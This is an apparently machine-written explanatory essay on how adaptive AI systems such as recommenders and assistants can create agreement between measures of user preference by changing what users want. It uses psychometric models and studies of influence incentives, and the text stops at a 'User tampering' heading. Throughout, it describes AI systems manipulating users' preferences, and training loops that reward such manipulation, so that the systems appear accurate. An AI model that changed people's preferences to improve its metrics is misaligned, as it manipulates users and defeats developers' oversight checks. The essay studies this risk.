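# How AI systems can create agreement between measures of what people want by changing what they want

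## How agreement between measures is used to check a model of what people want

A preference model is a statistical model of what a person wants. Recommender systems use such models to choose the next video or post for a user, and developers of AI assistants build them from people's ratings of the assistant's answers. A preference here means a person's disposition to want or value one thing over another. Researchers don't observe this disposition directly but infer it from measures. One common way to check the inference is to see whether measures of quite different kinds agree.

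Suppose a woman has had a video app for five weeks. She watches it for two hours a day. When the app's icon appears on a screen, the skin of her fingers conducts electricity slightly better, which is a standard sign of arousal. She reports on a questionnaire that she enjoys the app very much. Together, these measures are good evidence that she wants the app. Yet a month ago she opened it for only a few minutes at a time, her skin did not respond to the icon, and she rated the app as dull. The measures agreed then too, but they indicated that she didn't want it. Their agreement doesn't show whether the app found something she already wanted or caused her to want it.

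A model of what people want is hard to check because preferences can't be observed directly. A weather forecast can be compared with the weather, but a preference model that predicts clicks can only be compared with clicks, and a click is not a preference. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat the value of a recommendation like quality of life or political ideology, which social scientists can only estimate from other things. To anchor their model of notifications on Twitter, they assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet does not value it. This let them estimate how strongly other behaviour indicates value. Starting from even odds, a click raised the probability that the user valued the tweet to 0.65, and a reply raised it to 0.93. They declined to offer engagement figures as proof that the model worked, since they had set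 out to measure something other than engagement. One check they suggested instead was a comparison with what users say in surveys.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to treat people's answers as the standard for checking a model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a method of training an assistant on human ratings.) In one dataset, a single annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, an annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. They argue that a genuine preference tends to be stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. These are sensible tests of whether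 a preference exists, but a preference that an app had produced could pass all of them once it had become stable.

Researchers have no answer key for what people want, so they rely on convergence, which is agreement between channels about what a person prefers. The channels are different kinds of measurement, namely behaviour, physiology and self-report, and their agreement is usually given as a correlation across many people. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) cite the case of a historian who grows confident about a past event because numerous independent sources agree on it. Channels go wrong in different ways, so when they agree, the likeliest explanation is the preference they all measure.

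### How each channel goes wrong

Watch time is the obvious behavioural measure for a video app. Its typical error is that people do things for reasons other than wanting them. Milli and colleagues point out that users may reply to a post because it angers them. Users may also watch a video out of temptation, and after Twitter began playing videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user wanted to see it. Behaviour also depends on which options the app offers, since users can't choose anything else.

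The physiological measure in the example is skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. Brain recordings belong to the same channel. According to *Beyond Self-Report* (2018), a review of bodily measures in consumer research, skin conductance is a reliable indicator of preference but also varies with room temperature, caffeine, medication and the time of day. More seriously, it tracks arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, so a strong response to the icon of a work email program may well reflect dread. In the experiment in *Facial thermal variations* (2017), emotional pictures produced larger skin responses than neutral ones, but pleasant pictures produced no larger responses than unpleasant ones.

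Self-report can be as simple as a rating of the same icon. For *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* (2023), researchers showed people six social media icons and six dull ones, such as Settings and Maps, and asked how much each made them want to check the app. They then subtracted the average rating for the dull icons to remove each person's general tendency to agree with statements. Two errors are typical of self-report: people misreport what they want, and the wording of the question changes their answers. Wanting, the drive to seek something, also does not always match liking, the pleasure taken in it, so a questionnaire about enjoyment may miss a craving.

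Different measures of what people want do not automatically agree. *A Scoping Review on Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (2020) covers studies that showed methamphetamine users drug-related images or objects. In three of them, people who reported more craving also had more activity in reward-related regions of the brain. In another, neither heart rate nor skin conductance correlated with reported craving. Because measures can fail to agree, agreement between them needs an explanation, which is why it counts as evidence.

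### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The explanation may still be a bad one. Campbell and Fiske treated every measure as a combination of a trait (here, a preference) and a method (here, a channel), either of which can produce a correlation. In one of their examples, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The raters seem mostly to have recorded a general impression of each child, so the 0.74 correlation may not show that courteous children tend to be honest.

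Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below uses invented figures for two preferences, one for the video app and one for an audiobook app, each measured through three channels.

| | Video: behaviour | Audiobook: behaviour | Video: skin response | Audiobook: skin response | Video: self-report |
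|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook: behaviour | *0.30* | | | | |
| Video: skin response | **0.45** | 0.10 | | | |
| Audiobook: skin response | 0.12 | **0.40** | *0.35* | | |
| Video: self-report | **0.55** | 0.15 | **0.42** | 0.08 | |
| Audiobook: self-report | 0.11 | **0.50** | 0.09 | **0.41** | *0.33* |

Each of the six bold cells tests convergence by comparing two channels' measures of the same preference. Campbell and Fiske require these values to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. The other nine cells are used for the discriminant check, which tests whether measures of different preferences correlate merely because they share a method. A bold value should exceed the plain values in its row and column, which compare different preferences measured through different channels. It should also exceed the italic values, which compare different preferences measured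 through the same channel. Finally, the preferences should relate to one another in the same pattern in every channel. Two preferences give hardly any pattern to compare, so a serious study would include more.

The invented data pass the test. If the italic values had been 0.70, a sceptic could reply that the sensors had picked out people with reactive skin and the questionnaires had picked out people who tick high numbers.

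In the studies Campbell and Fiske collected, the method of measurement usually accounted for more of the variation than the trait did. In one study of rats that they reanalysed, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. This was about as high as the wheel's retest correlations for hunger (0.83) and thirst (0.92). But hunger measured on the wheel correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where the animal has to cross a barrier to reach its goal.

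The logic of the original comparisons has held up better than the statistics. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparisons but corrects the correlations for measurement error and adds a formal test for each comparison. Researchers who study AI have also adopted the vocabulary, sometimes for less demanding tests. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how far users feel that an AI system is aligned with them. In a sample of 225 people, its two factors correlated at only 0.17 and 0.11 with a general affinity for technology, which is proper discriminant evidence. But the comparison scales were also questionnaires, so even a strong result would not be evidence of convergence between channels.

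### The assumption that the preference stays put

Using agreement as a check assumes that the preference doesn't change while researchers measure it. Campbell and Fiske encountered a problem with this assumption in the rat study, which had also measured sexual drive in both devices. The two measures correlated at 0.44, not far below the figure for hunger. Campbell and Fiske refused to count this as evidence of validity, because the obstruction-box measurement came before the animals had an opportunity for sex and the activity-wheel measurement came after it. The two devices were presumably measuring different levels of drive.

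An adaptive system can change what a person wants before anyone measures it. A recommender chooses what a person sees, records the response, updates its model and chooses again. Each round gives the model information about the person, but it also gives the person an experience that can change their preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite the mere-exposure effect, in which people accept and like a type of content more as they see more of it. They add that a narrow selection makes users more predictable, which makes the model look more accurate. An assistant can also change what a person wants through conversation. It chooses which options to mention, in what order and in what words, and its developers then train it on whether the person approved. Even a neutral question may have some effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026),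 in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people form their preferences when asked about them, and conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention.

After a month, the new habit may show in watch time, skin response and questionnaire answers, and every condition on the matrix may hold. All three measures would then be accurately recording a preference that the system produced. How much the shift adds to the correlations between measures depends on how much it varies between users, since an equal change in every user leaves the correlations unchanged. A system can cause the shift by accident, even without an influence incentive, meaning a training objective under which every best-scoring policy changes people's preferences.

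Ashton and Franklin conclude that once people have used an adaptive system for some time, it becomes impossible to know whether the system is doing a good job or has altered its users' preferences so that it appears to. That is right if the only evidence is those users' records, but too strong if researchers can also study comparable people who were randomly assigned to go without the system.

Repeated measurement can show that a preference changed, but not what changed it. Marsh and colleagues describe designs in which occasions take the place of methods, so that researchers measure each trait at several points in time. A change between occasions could be a natural preference shift, because tastes drift even without an app. An induced preference shift is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026)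 urges developers to interpret a benchmark score as alignment with a specified population under specified conditions, not as a timeless measure of human values. For a system that may change its users, those conditions should include how long they have already used it.

### Biased measures, changed preferences and changed beliefs

A measure of wanting can rise even when the preference has not changed. Suppose the developers of the video app switch on autoplay in the third week. Watch time goes up, but it is now a biased measure because it includes time when nobody is looking at the screen. There is no reason for skin response and stated enjoyment to rise too, so comparing the channels should reveal the bias, and watch time should fall again when the developers switch autoplay off. Comparing channels helps less when one bias affects several of them. For instance, a red notification badge on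 the icon might raise both her arousal and the number of times she opens the app.

A change of belief is harder to detect. Suppose the woman has wanted to learn the cello for years, and in the second week she discovers that the app is full of good cello lessons. All her measures rise together, but she still wants what she wanted before and has only learned where to get it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) capture this difference by distinguishing conative mental states, which concern how the world ought to be, from cognitive ones, which concern how it is. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) concede that researchers often use "preference" for beliefs as well, so much of the debate on manipulating preferences also concerns manipulating beliefs.

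We can tell a change in belief from a change in preference by holding the information fixed. If a friend could have made a user just as enthusiastic by telling her about the app's cello lessons on the first day, the app changed a belief. If she still wants the app after the lessons are removed, and she knows they are gone, her preference has changed. The same test works for false beliefs. If an app leads her to think that all her colleagues use it, and she stays interested after learning that they don't, more than her belief has changed.

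A user's reasons for opening an app can change in about a month. A woman may first open it for cello lessons, then stay longer than she intended because of autoplay, and by the fifth week open it without thinking of the cello. By then, the measures of what she wants agree closely, but only her new desire for the app itself might be an induced preference shift.

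## Calculating what agreement shows after the system has changed the preference

By the fifth week, all three channels agree that the woman wants the video app. A small model can show how much this agreement reveals about what she wanted before the system changed her preference. It is based on classical test theory, in which a test score is a true score plus an error. Here the true score is the strength of a person's preference for the app, and each channel measures it with its own error.

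Preferences and errors both vary from person to person. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this variation. Suppose the preference and each channel's error each have variance 1 across people, and the errors are unrelated to the preference and to one another. The scores in each channel then have variance 1 + 1 = 2. Two channels share only the preference, so their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 1. Because the two channels have equal variances, their correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, or 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50.

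A researcher would probably average the three channels. Averaging leaves the preference unchanged but reduces the error variance to 1/3, because independent errors partly cancel. The average therefore correlates with the preference at 1/√(1 + 1/3) = 0.87. So before anyone has used the app, the average measures the preference fairly well, even though the correlation between channels is modest.

Now suppose people use the app for a month, and the researcher then measures them again and finds that every pair of channels correlates at 0.80. At least three different changes could have produced this apparent improvement in the measure.

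### Three routes to a correlation of 0.80

Suppose the app has changed what people want by adding a shift to each person's preference, positive for some people and negative for others, with variance 3 and no relation to the baseline preference. The current preference then has variance 1 + 3 = 4. The errors still have variance 1, so the channels correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. The average of the three channels has variance 4 + 1/3 and correlates with the current preference at 2/√(4 + 1/3) = 0.96. But its covariance with the baseline preference is still only 1, so that correlation is 1/√(4 + 1/3) = 0.48. If the woman started one unit below the mean and the app shifted her preference up by three units, her channels might now read 1.6, 2.9 and 1.8. All three correctly indicate that she is now keen on the app, but nobody could work out from them that she began as one of its less interested users.

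Alternatively, people's preferences may stay the same while their behavior and answers become more predictable. After a month they open the app by mistake less often, and they no longer have to guess when asked on a questionnaire whether they enjoy it. If the error variance in each channel falls to 0.25, the channels correlate with one another at 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. The average then correlates with the preference at 1/√(1 + 0.25/3) = 0.96. The measure has improved, because this is still the baseline preference.

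The channels may instead have come to share an error. Suppose the app keeps telling people that they love cooking videos. They open more of them, feel some excitement when they see one and give them high ratings, all without wanting them any more than before. Each error still has variance 1, but any two errors now have a covariance of 0.6. Any two channels then have a covariance of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and each has a variance of 2, so they correlate at 0.80 again. Averaging the three channels keeps all of the shared 0.6 and a third of the remaining 0.4, so the average has an error variance of 0.73 and correlates with the preference at 1/√1.73 = 0.76. That is worse than the 0.87 from before the app, although the channels agree much more closely.

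The table collects these figures, along with a case in which agreement falls.

| | Variance of the preference | Variance of each error | Covariance of the errors | Correlation between channels | Average and current preference | Average and baseline preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Preferences shift | 4 | 1 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.96 | 0.48 |
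| Errors shrink | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Channels share an error | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | **0.80** | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Everyone moves toward one point | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the three rows with 0.80, every pair of channels has the same correlation, so a researcher can't tell from the correlations alone which change took place. More channels of the same kind would not help. The average of a very large number of them would correlate with the baseline preference at 0.50 if preferences had shifted, at 0.79 if the channels shared an error, and at almost 1 if the errors had only shrunk. Statistical corrections for measurement error don't solve the problem either. If preferences shifted, a correction raises 0.48 only to 0.50, the correlation between the old preference and the new one, because it removes noise and the shift isn't noise.

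A larger shift would make the check look even better. If the shift's variance were 8 instead of 3, the channels would correlate at 0.90, but their average's correlation with the baseline preference would drop to 0.33.

### An accurate measure of the wrong preference

Someone who relies on the check could object that the measure works very well after preferences have shifted. It correlates at 0.96 with what people now want, compared with 0.87 before. This is correct, and a developer who only needs to predict what users will open tonight has no reason to complain. What fails is the inference from the current preference to the earlier one. A developer makes that inference by claiming that the system found out what its users wanted, if "wanted" means before they used it. (Whether the earlier preference should count for more than the current one is a separate question.)

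The figure of 0.48 depends on the assumption that the shift is unrelated to the baseline preference. Suppose instead that the app doubles everyone's distance from the mean, making interested people more interested and uninterested people less so. A recommender that shows people more of what they already click on might do something like this. The preference again has variance 4 and the channels again correlate at 0.80, but the average now correlates at 0.96 with the baseline preference as well, because people have kept their places in the ranking. So even a high correlation with the baseline preference doesn't prove that the system left preferences alone. The arithmetic would be the same if the preferences had shifted naturally.

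Latent state–trait theory divides a person's true score into a trait that is stable across occasions and a deviation specific to one occasion (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025, *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*). *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory* divides a measure's reliability in the same way, into consistency (the trait's share) and occasion specificity (the deviation's share). If the app's shift lasted only for the day of the measurement, each channel's reliability of 0.80 would consist of 0.20 consistency and 0.60 occasion specificity, so the scores would be highly reliable but mostly reflect people's state that day.

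This helps less with a shift that lasts. In Tinhof and Mayer's example, 425 people completed a personality questionnaire twice, about 11 days apart. If an app had changed people's preferences a month before the first of two such sessions, the shift would be present in both, and the model would count it as part of the trait. Consistency would then be 0.80, and the researcher might well conclude that the preference was settled, which would be true only of the period after the app changed it.

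### Common-method variance

The shared error in the model is a version of a textbook problem, common-method variance, which is variation that several measures share because of how researchers measure something and not because of the thing itself. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) collected seven studies that had separated the sources of variation in scores, most of them by reanalysing matrices of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed. On average, the trait being measured accounted for 41% of the variance, the method for 24% and random error for 33%. The method's share ranged from 18% to 32% across the studies.

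In the model, shared error makes up 0.6 of each channel's variance of 2, or 30%, which is towards the top of that range. The preference makes up 50%, so a researcher who took the correlation of 0.80 as the preference's share would overstate it by 30 percentage points. The figures from Podsakoff and colleagues largely describe what measures share when they use the same method, such as a questionnaire, so they don't show that errors of this size are common in a three-channel check. For the model's figure to apply, a viewing log, a skin sensor and a questionnaire would all have to share an error, which ought to be rarer.

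One standard remedy is to take measures from different sources. Podsakoff and colleagues compared 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses and found that correlations between ratings from the same source were, on average, 1.6 to 2.5 times as high as those between ratings from different sources. Measuring at different times made less difference. They also report that some scholars consider the whole problem exaggerated, or even an urban legend. The comparison of sources doesn't fully refute these sceptics. A colleague who rates an employee's job satisfaction avoids the employee's biases but also knows less about it, which would lower the correlation too.

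The more pressing problem for a check on preferences is that all three channels come from the same person, so one influence can bias them all, as the notification badge could bias two. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which induced moods produced correlated changes in behaviour, physiology and experience. If an app plays a cheerful clip just before the measurement, some users may browse longer, show more arousal and give higher ratings without wanting the app any more than before.

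Telling people what they like could have a similar effect, and there is some evidence that a targeted ad does this implicitly. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue that such an ad can act as a label. In one of their experiments, 188 students browsed the web and then saw an ad for a restaurant offering "sophisticated" American food (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). Everyone saw the same ad, but the researchers told some students that it was based on their browsing. These students were more likely than the others to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant.

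This experiment is hard to place in a single row of the table. The students may have been acting to match a label, which would be a shared error, or they may have come to want the food, which would be a shift. Another experiment fits either reading too: people who had seen a targeted ad for an environmentally friendly product were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The label also had to be plausible, since targeted ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. An error that mainly affects people who already lean toward what the label describes would be related to their preference, contrary to the model's assumption, and the average would probably track the baseline preference somewhat better than 0.76.

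Shared influences can also lower agreement. Suppose that people who are embarrassed by how much they watch play down their enjoyment in the questionnaire, and that the errors in every other pair of channels also tend to run in opposite directions. If each pair of errors has a covariance of −0.3, the channels correlate at (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35. But the errors largely cancel when the channels are averaged, so the average correlates with the preference at 0.94. Stronger agreement between channels therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better measure of the preference.

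These calculations assume that a single preference drives all three channels. Researchers disagree about the equivalent assumption for emotions, as Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Coherence of emotional response systems*. On what they call the latent view, a charging bear activates fear, which then produces the feeling, the racing heart and the flight. On the emergent view, there is no such central mechanism, so the responses can occur separately, and people perceive an emotion when enough of them happen together. Mauss and colleagues take a position in between and expect some coherence, but more in some people and situations than in others. If preferences are partly emergent, channels may agree because one influences another. For example, a user who notices that she opens an app every evening may conclude that she must like it. Her questionnaire will then agree with her behaviour,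 even though neither measures a separate preference.

### Passing the discriminant check

A shift confined to one preference easily passes the discriminant check. Suppose that people's preferences for the video app and the audiobook app each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.3, and that the errors in a channel's measures of the two apps have a covariance of 0.4, because someone with reactive skin responds to both icons. Before the video app changes anything, the channels correlate at 0.50 for each app. Measures of different apps correlate at 0.3/2 = 0.15 through different channels and at (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35 through the same channel, so the figures pass the check.

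Adding the shift of variance 3 to the video preference alone raises the variance of its measures to 5, while measures of the audiobook preference still have variance 2. Agreement about the video app rises to 0.80, and agreement about the audiobook app stays at 0.50. The correlations between the two apps fall to 0.3/√10 = 0.09 through different channels and 0.7/√10 = 0.22 through the same one. They fall because the shift adds variation unrelated to audiobooks, so what the two sets of measures have in common is a smaller share of the total. The data therefore pass the check by a wider margin than before the app changed anyone's preference.

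A shared error can also pass the discriminant check if it concerns only the video app. For example, the app might tell people that they loved its videos and not mention audiobooks. Agreement about the video app would then be 0.80, and the correlations between measures of different apps would stay at 0.15 and 0.35. The check is better at exposing broad influences. If a good mood gave every measure of both apps a shared error of variance 0.6, measures of different apps through different channels would correlate at (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 instead of 0.15, and a researcher should notice. But a real shift would also look suspicious if it moved both preferences together. Adding the same shift of variance 3 to each preference would raise that correlation to 3.3/5 = 0.66. The result of the check therefore depends on how widely an influence spreads, and gives little indication of whether a preference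 is old or new.

### When everyone moves toward one point

A system can also change preferences a great deal while agreement falls. Suppose the app halves each person's baseline preference and then adds 2. If the mean was 0, people at −1, 0 and 1 move to 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The average preference rises by two of the original standard deviations, and everyone gets closer to 4, the one value this rule leaves unchanged. Halving the preferences reduces their variance to a quarter, so the channels now correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20. A second round of the same change would raise the mean to 3 and lower the correlation to 0.06. People would want the app more than before, but a researcher who looked only at agreement might conclude that the channels had stopped measuring anything.

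This happens because a correlation across people reflects how consistently the channels rank them, and the app has left little difference between them. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) describe the same effect in laboratory tasks in *The reliability paradox*. With measurement error held constant, a measure becomes less reliable as the people it measures become more alike. In one task, students reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring its neighbours, and they were slower when the neighbours pointed the other way. The effect is robust, but individual differences in this slowing had a retest reliability after three weeks of only 0.40 in one study and 0.57 in another. The most extreme example was the tendency to identify a large letter faster than the small letters it is made of, which was about the same size in each session but had an estimated reliability of zero.

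Low reliability makes a large change in the mean look smaller but doesn't hide it. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* warns that unreliable measures weaken comparisons between groups as well as correlations. In the model, when the preference rises by two standard deviations, the scores of a single channel rise by only 2/√2 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations. A rise of that size is still easy to see by comparing means, but a correlation doesn't take means into account.

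Correlations across items within one person can move in the opposite direction. Suppose researchers measure how much one woman wants each of many kinds of video and correlate the channels across those kinds. Her preferences and the errors in each channel both have variance 1, so the channels start with a correlation of 0.50. The app then promotes half of the kinds, changing her preference for each to half its old value plus 2, and leaves the rest alone. Her preferences now have an average variance of (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625 within the two halves, and the gap of 2 between the halves' means adds 1. The correlation between the channels rises to 1.625/2.625 = 0.62.

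If the app does this to everyone, the channels agree better than before about which videos each person prefers (0.62), but much worse about which people like a given promoted kind most (0.20). Both figures are correct, so "agreement" could refer to either one unless the check states whether it correlated people or items.

Real data show similar gaps when researchers follow people over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Across people, faster typists make fewer errors because they are more practised, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. In one of the samples they analysed, 78 people rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people but at an average of 0.47 within a person. In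 four of their nine comparisons, the two kinds of correlation were close on average, although individuals still varied widely.

Correlating the channels across the woman's five weeks with the app would give yet another result. The channels agree across those weeks because her preference changed. If it had stayed the same, her scores would have varied from week to week only because of their errors, and channels with independent errors would not have correlated.

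## Finding out whether training rewards the system for changing preferences

A change in preferences can make the channels agree more closely, but that alone is no reason to expect a system to cause one. The video app might have changed what the woman wants by accident, or its developers might have trained it in a way that favours policies that change people. An accidental shift can go in any direction and may stay small. But training strengthens whatever raises the score, so a shift that raises it is likely to grow. Whether training favours such policies depends on what the developers measure, when they measure it and how they use the result.

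### Algorithms that change their own inputs

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting its users better, or by making recommendations that change the users until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. This can happen because the same people click on different things or because some people leave the service. Departures can raise agreement between channels even if nobody's preferences change. If users with middling preferences leave, those who remain differ more from one another, so the channels correlate more strongly.

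Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance because training never connects a recommendation with its later effects on the user. They built two very simple tasks to test which training methods keep such an incentive hidden.

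In one task, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The learner's objective counts only the current round, so the learner should defect.

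With ordinary training, the learners almost never took either shortcut. Krueger and colleagues then kept the rewards the same but added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, many learners gave up reward in the current round to get more in the next.

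The shortcut appears partly because an outer loop can compare results over a longer period than the learner's own objective covers. But it also appeared when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the outer loop compares learners. This kind of correlation can lead to cooperation even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it gave no weight to future rewards.

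Many development teams run their own outer loop, in which they test several versions of a recommender on live users, keep the one with the best figures and build the next version from it. Even if each version optimises only for the next click, the team may select the one that changed its users in the most profitable way.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner invests in one copy, the benefit goes to the learner that gets that copy next. This brought behavior in both tasks nearly back to normal, though with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20% in the prisoner's dilemma. Context swapping did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. They designed that simulation so that showing an article always raised users' interest in its topic, and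 tested whether the outer loop would increase the resulting drift. The outer loop did increase it, but at equal accuracy the extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than about 60% of the time. The absence of extra drift in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one won't cause it.

### A decision model in which the person can change

These tasks contain no explicit preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents preferences by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that acts in steps. An MDP has sets of states *S* and actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R*. Using *R* in a standard MDP to represent what a person wants assumes that the person judges the same action the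 same way throughout.

A Dynamic Reward MDP drops this assumption. It consists of ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩, where Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), so an action can change the person as well as the world. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>) is the value that a person in state θ places on what happened. Carroll and colleagues include in θ anything that affects this judgement, such as beliefs and moods, so the model alone doesn't distinguish a user who has learned about the cello lessons from one who has developed a craving for the app.

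Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an assumed inaction policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, which always does nothing. They call the person's sequence of cognitive states under that policy the natural evolution, and a policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution of sequences. An influence incentive exists when every optimal policy influences the person, so a single optimal policy that doesn't is enough to rule it out. The definition also covers side effects, since the objective doesn't have to reward the change itself as long as every optimal policy causes it.

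Recommenders that use reinforcement learning typically add up engagement over time, and each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat them as maximising the real-time reward, the sum of *R*<sub>θt</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>) over a horizon of *H* steps. In their main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

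| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if the system always exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure yields 110 less reward than doing nothing, and each later one yields 90 more. When the horizon is three steps or longer, the policy with the highest total reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected strongly at the start.

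A sceptic could argue that the −100 is too small, because a man who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist should count all the later exposures against the first one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own figures in response, and neither version of him would have a reason to stop. They also use the same rewards in an example where an AI trainer nudges a tired woman off the couch and leaves her glad of it, so an influence incentive doesn't prove that the influence is bad.

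A higher reward for influence doesn't prove that anyone wants it. In another of their examples, a person originally values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states, the person would rather the system did nothing. Yet over two steps, influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25, while two steps of inaction earn 10. The system gains by moving the person into a state where both actions score higher. An app that made its users click more on whatever it showed them would gain in the same way.

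### What Theorem 1 requires

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximising real-time reward produces an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. Their Theorem 1 applies to a finite Dynamic Reward MDP with deterministic transitions and exactly two cognitive states, one original and one influenced. The person starts in the original state and can leave it only if the system takes a particular influence action in a world state that the system can reach. The person must then be unable to return. Finally, some policy must earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the influence than any policy can earn without it.

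The proof depends on influence causing only a one-time loss of reward. The system may lose a great deal of reward while reaching the right moment and taking the influence action. But the advantage afterwards accumulates with every step, so it eventually exceeds that loss, however large.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, though the arithmetic is much the same. It also doesn't cover tastes that fade or change at random. An incentive may still exist in these cases, but someone has to work through each one to find out. The conditions also don't specify how long "long enough" is. If influence lost 1,000 points at first and then gained one point per step, the horizon would have to extend more than 1,000 steps past the change.

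### Why a short horizon is no guarantee

Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of the training horizon, and only two of them suggest that it is safer to train systems to look just one step ahead. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes 20 steps if training covers only 10. A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence people by ending before the gains make up for the initial loss, as with Bob at two steps.

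The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that considers only the next click will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon takes the later loss into account and serves news instead. They say this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons, but add that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a system to learn how to form addictive habits.

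It is also not always obvious how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a team trains a model to predict how long a user's session will last after each possible recommendation, and the recommender picks the video with the highest prediction. The team collects data from this recommender, retrains the model and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a form of policy improvement, even though each choice looks short-sighted. Under mild assumptions, it converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session. They caution that real predictions contain errors and real users keep changing, so an actual recommender may never reach that policy. Still, if the model predicted agreement between channels at the end of the month, the effective horizon would be a month.

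### User tampering

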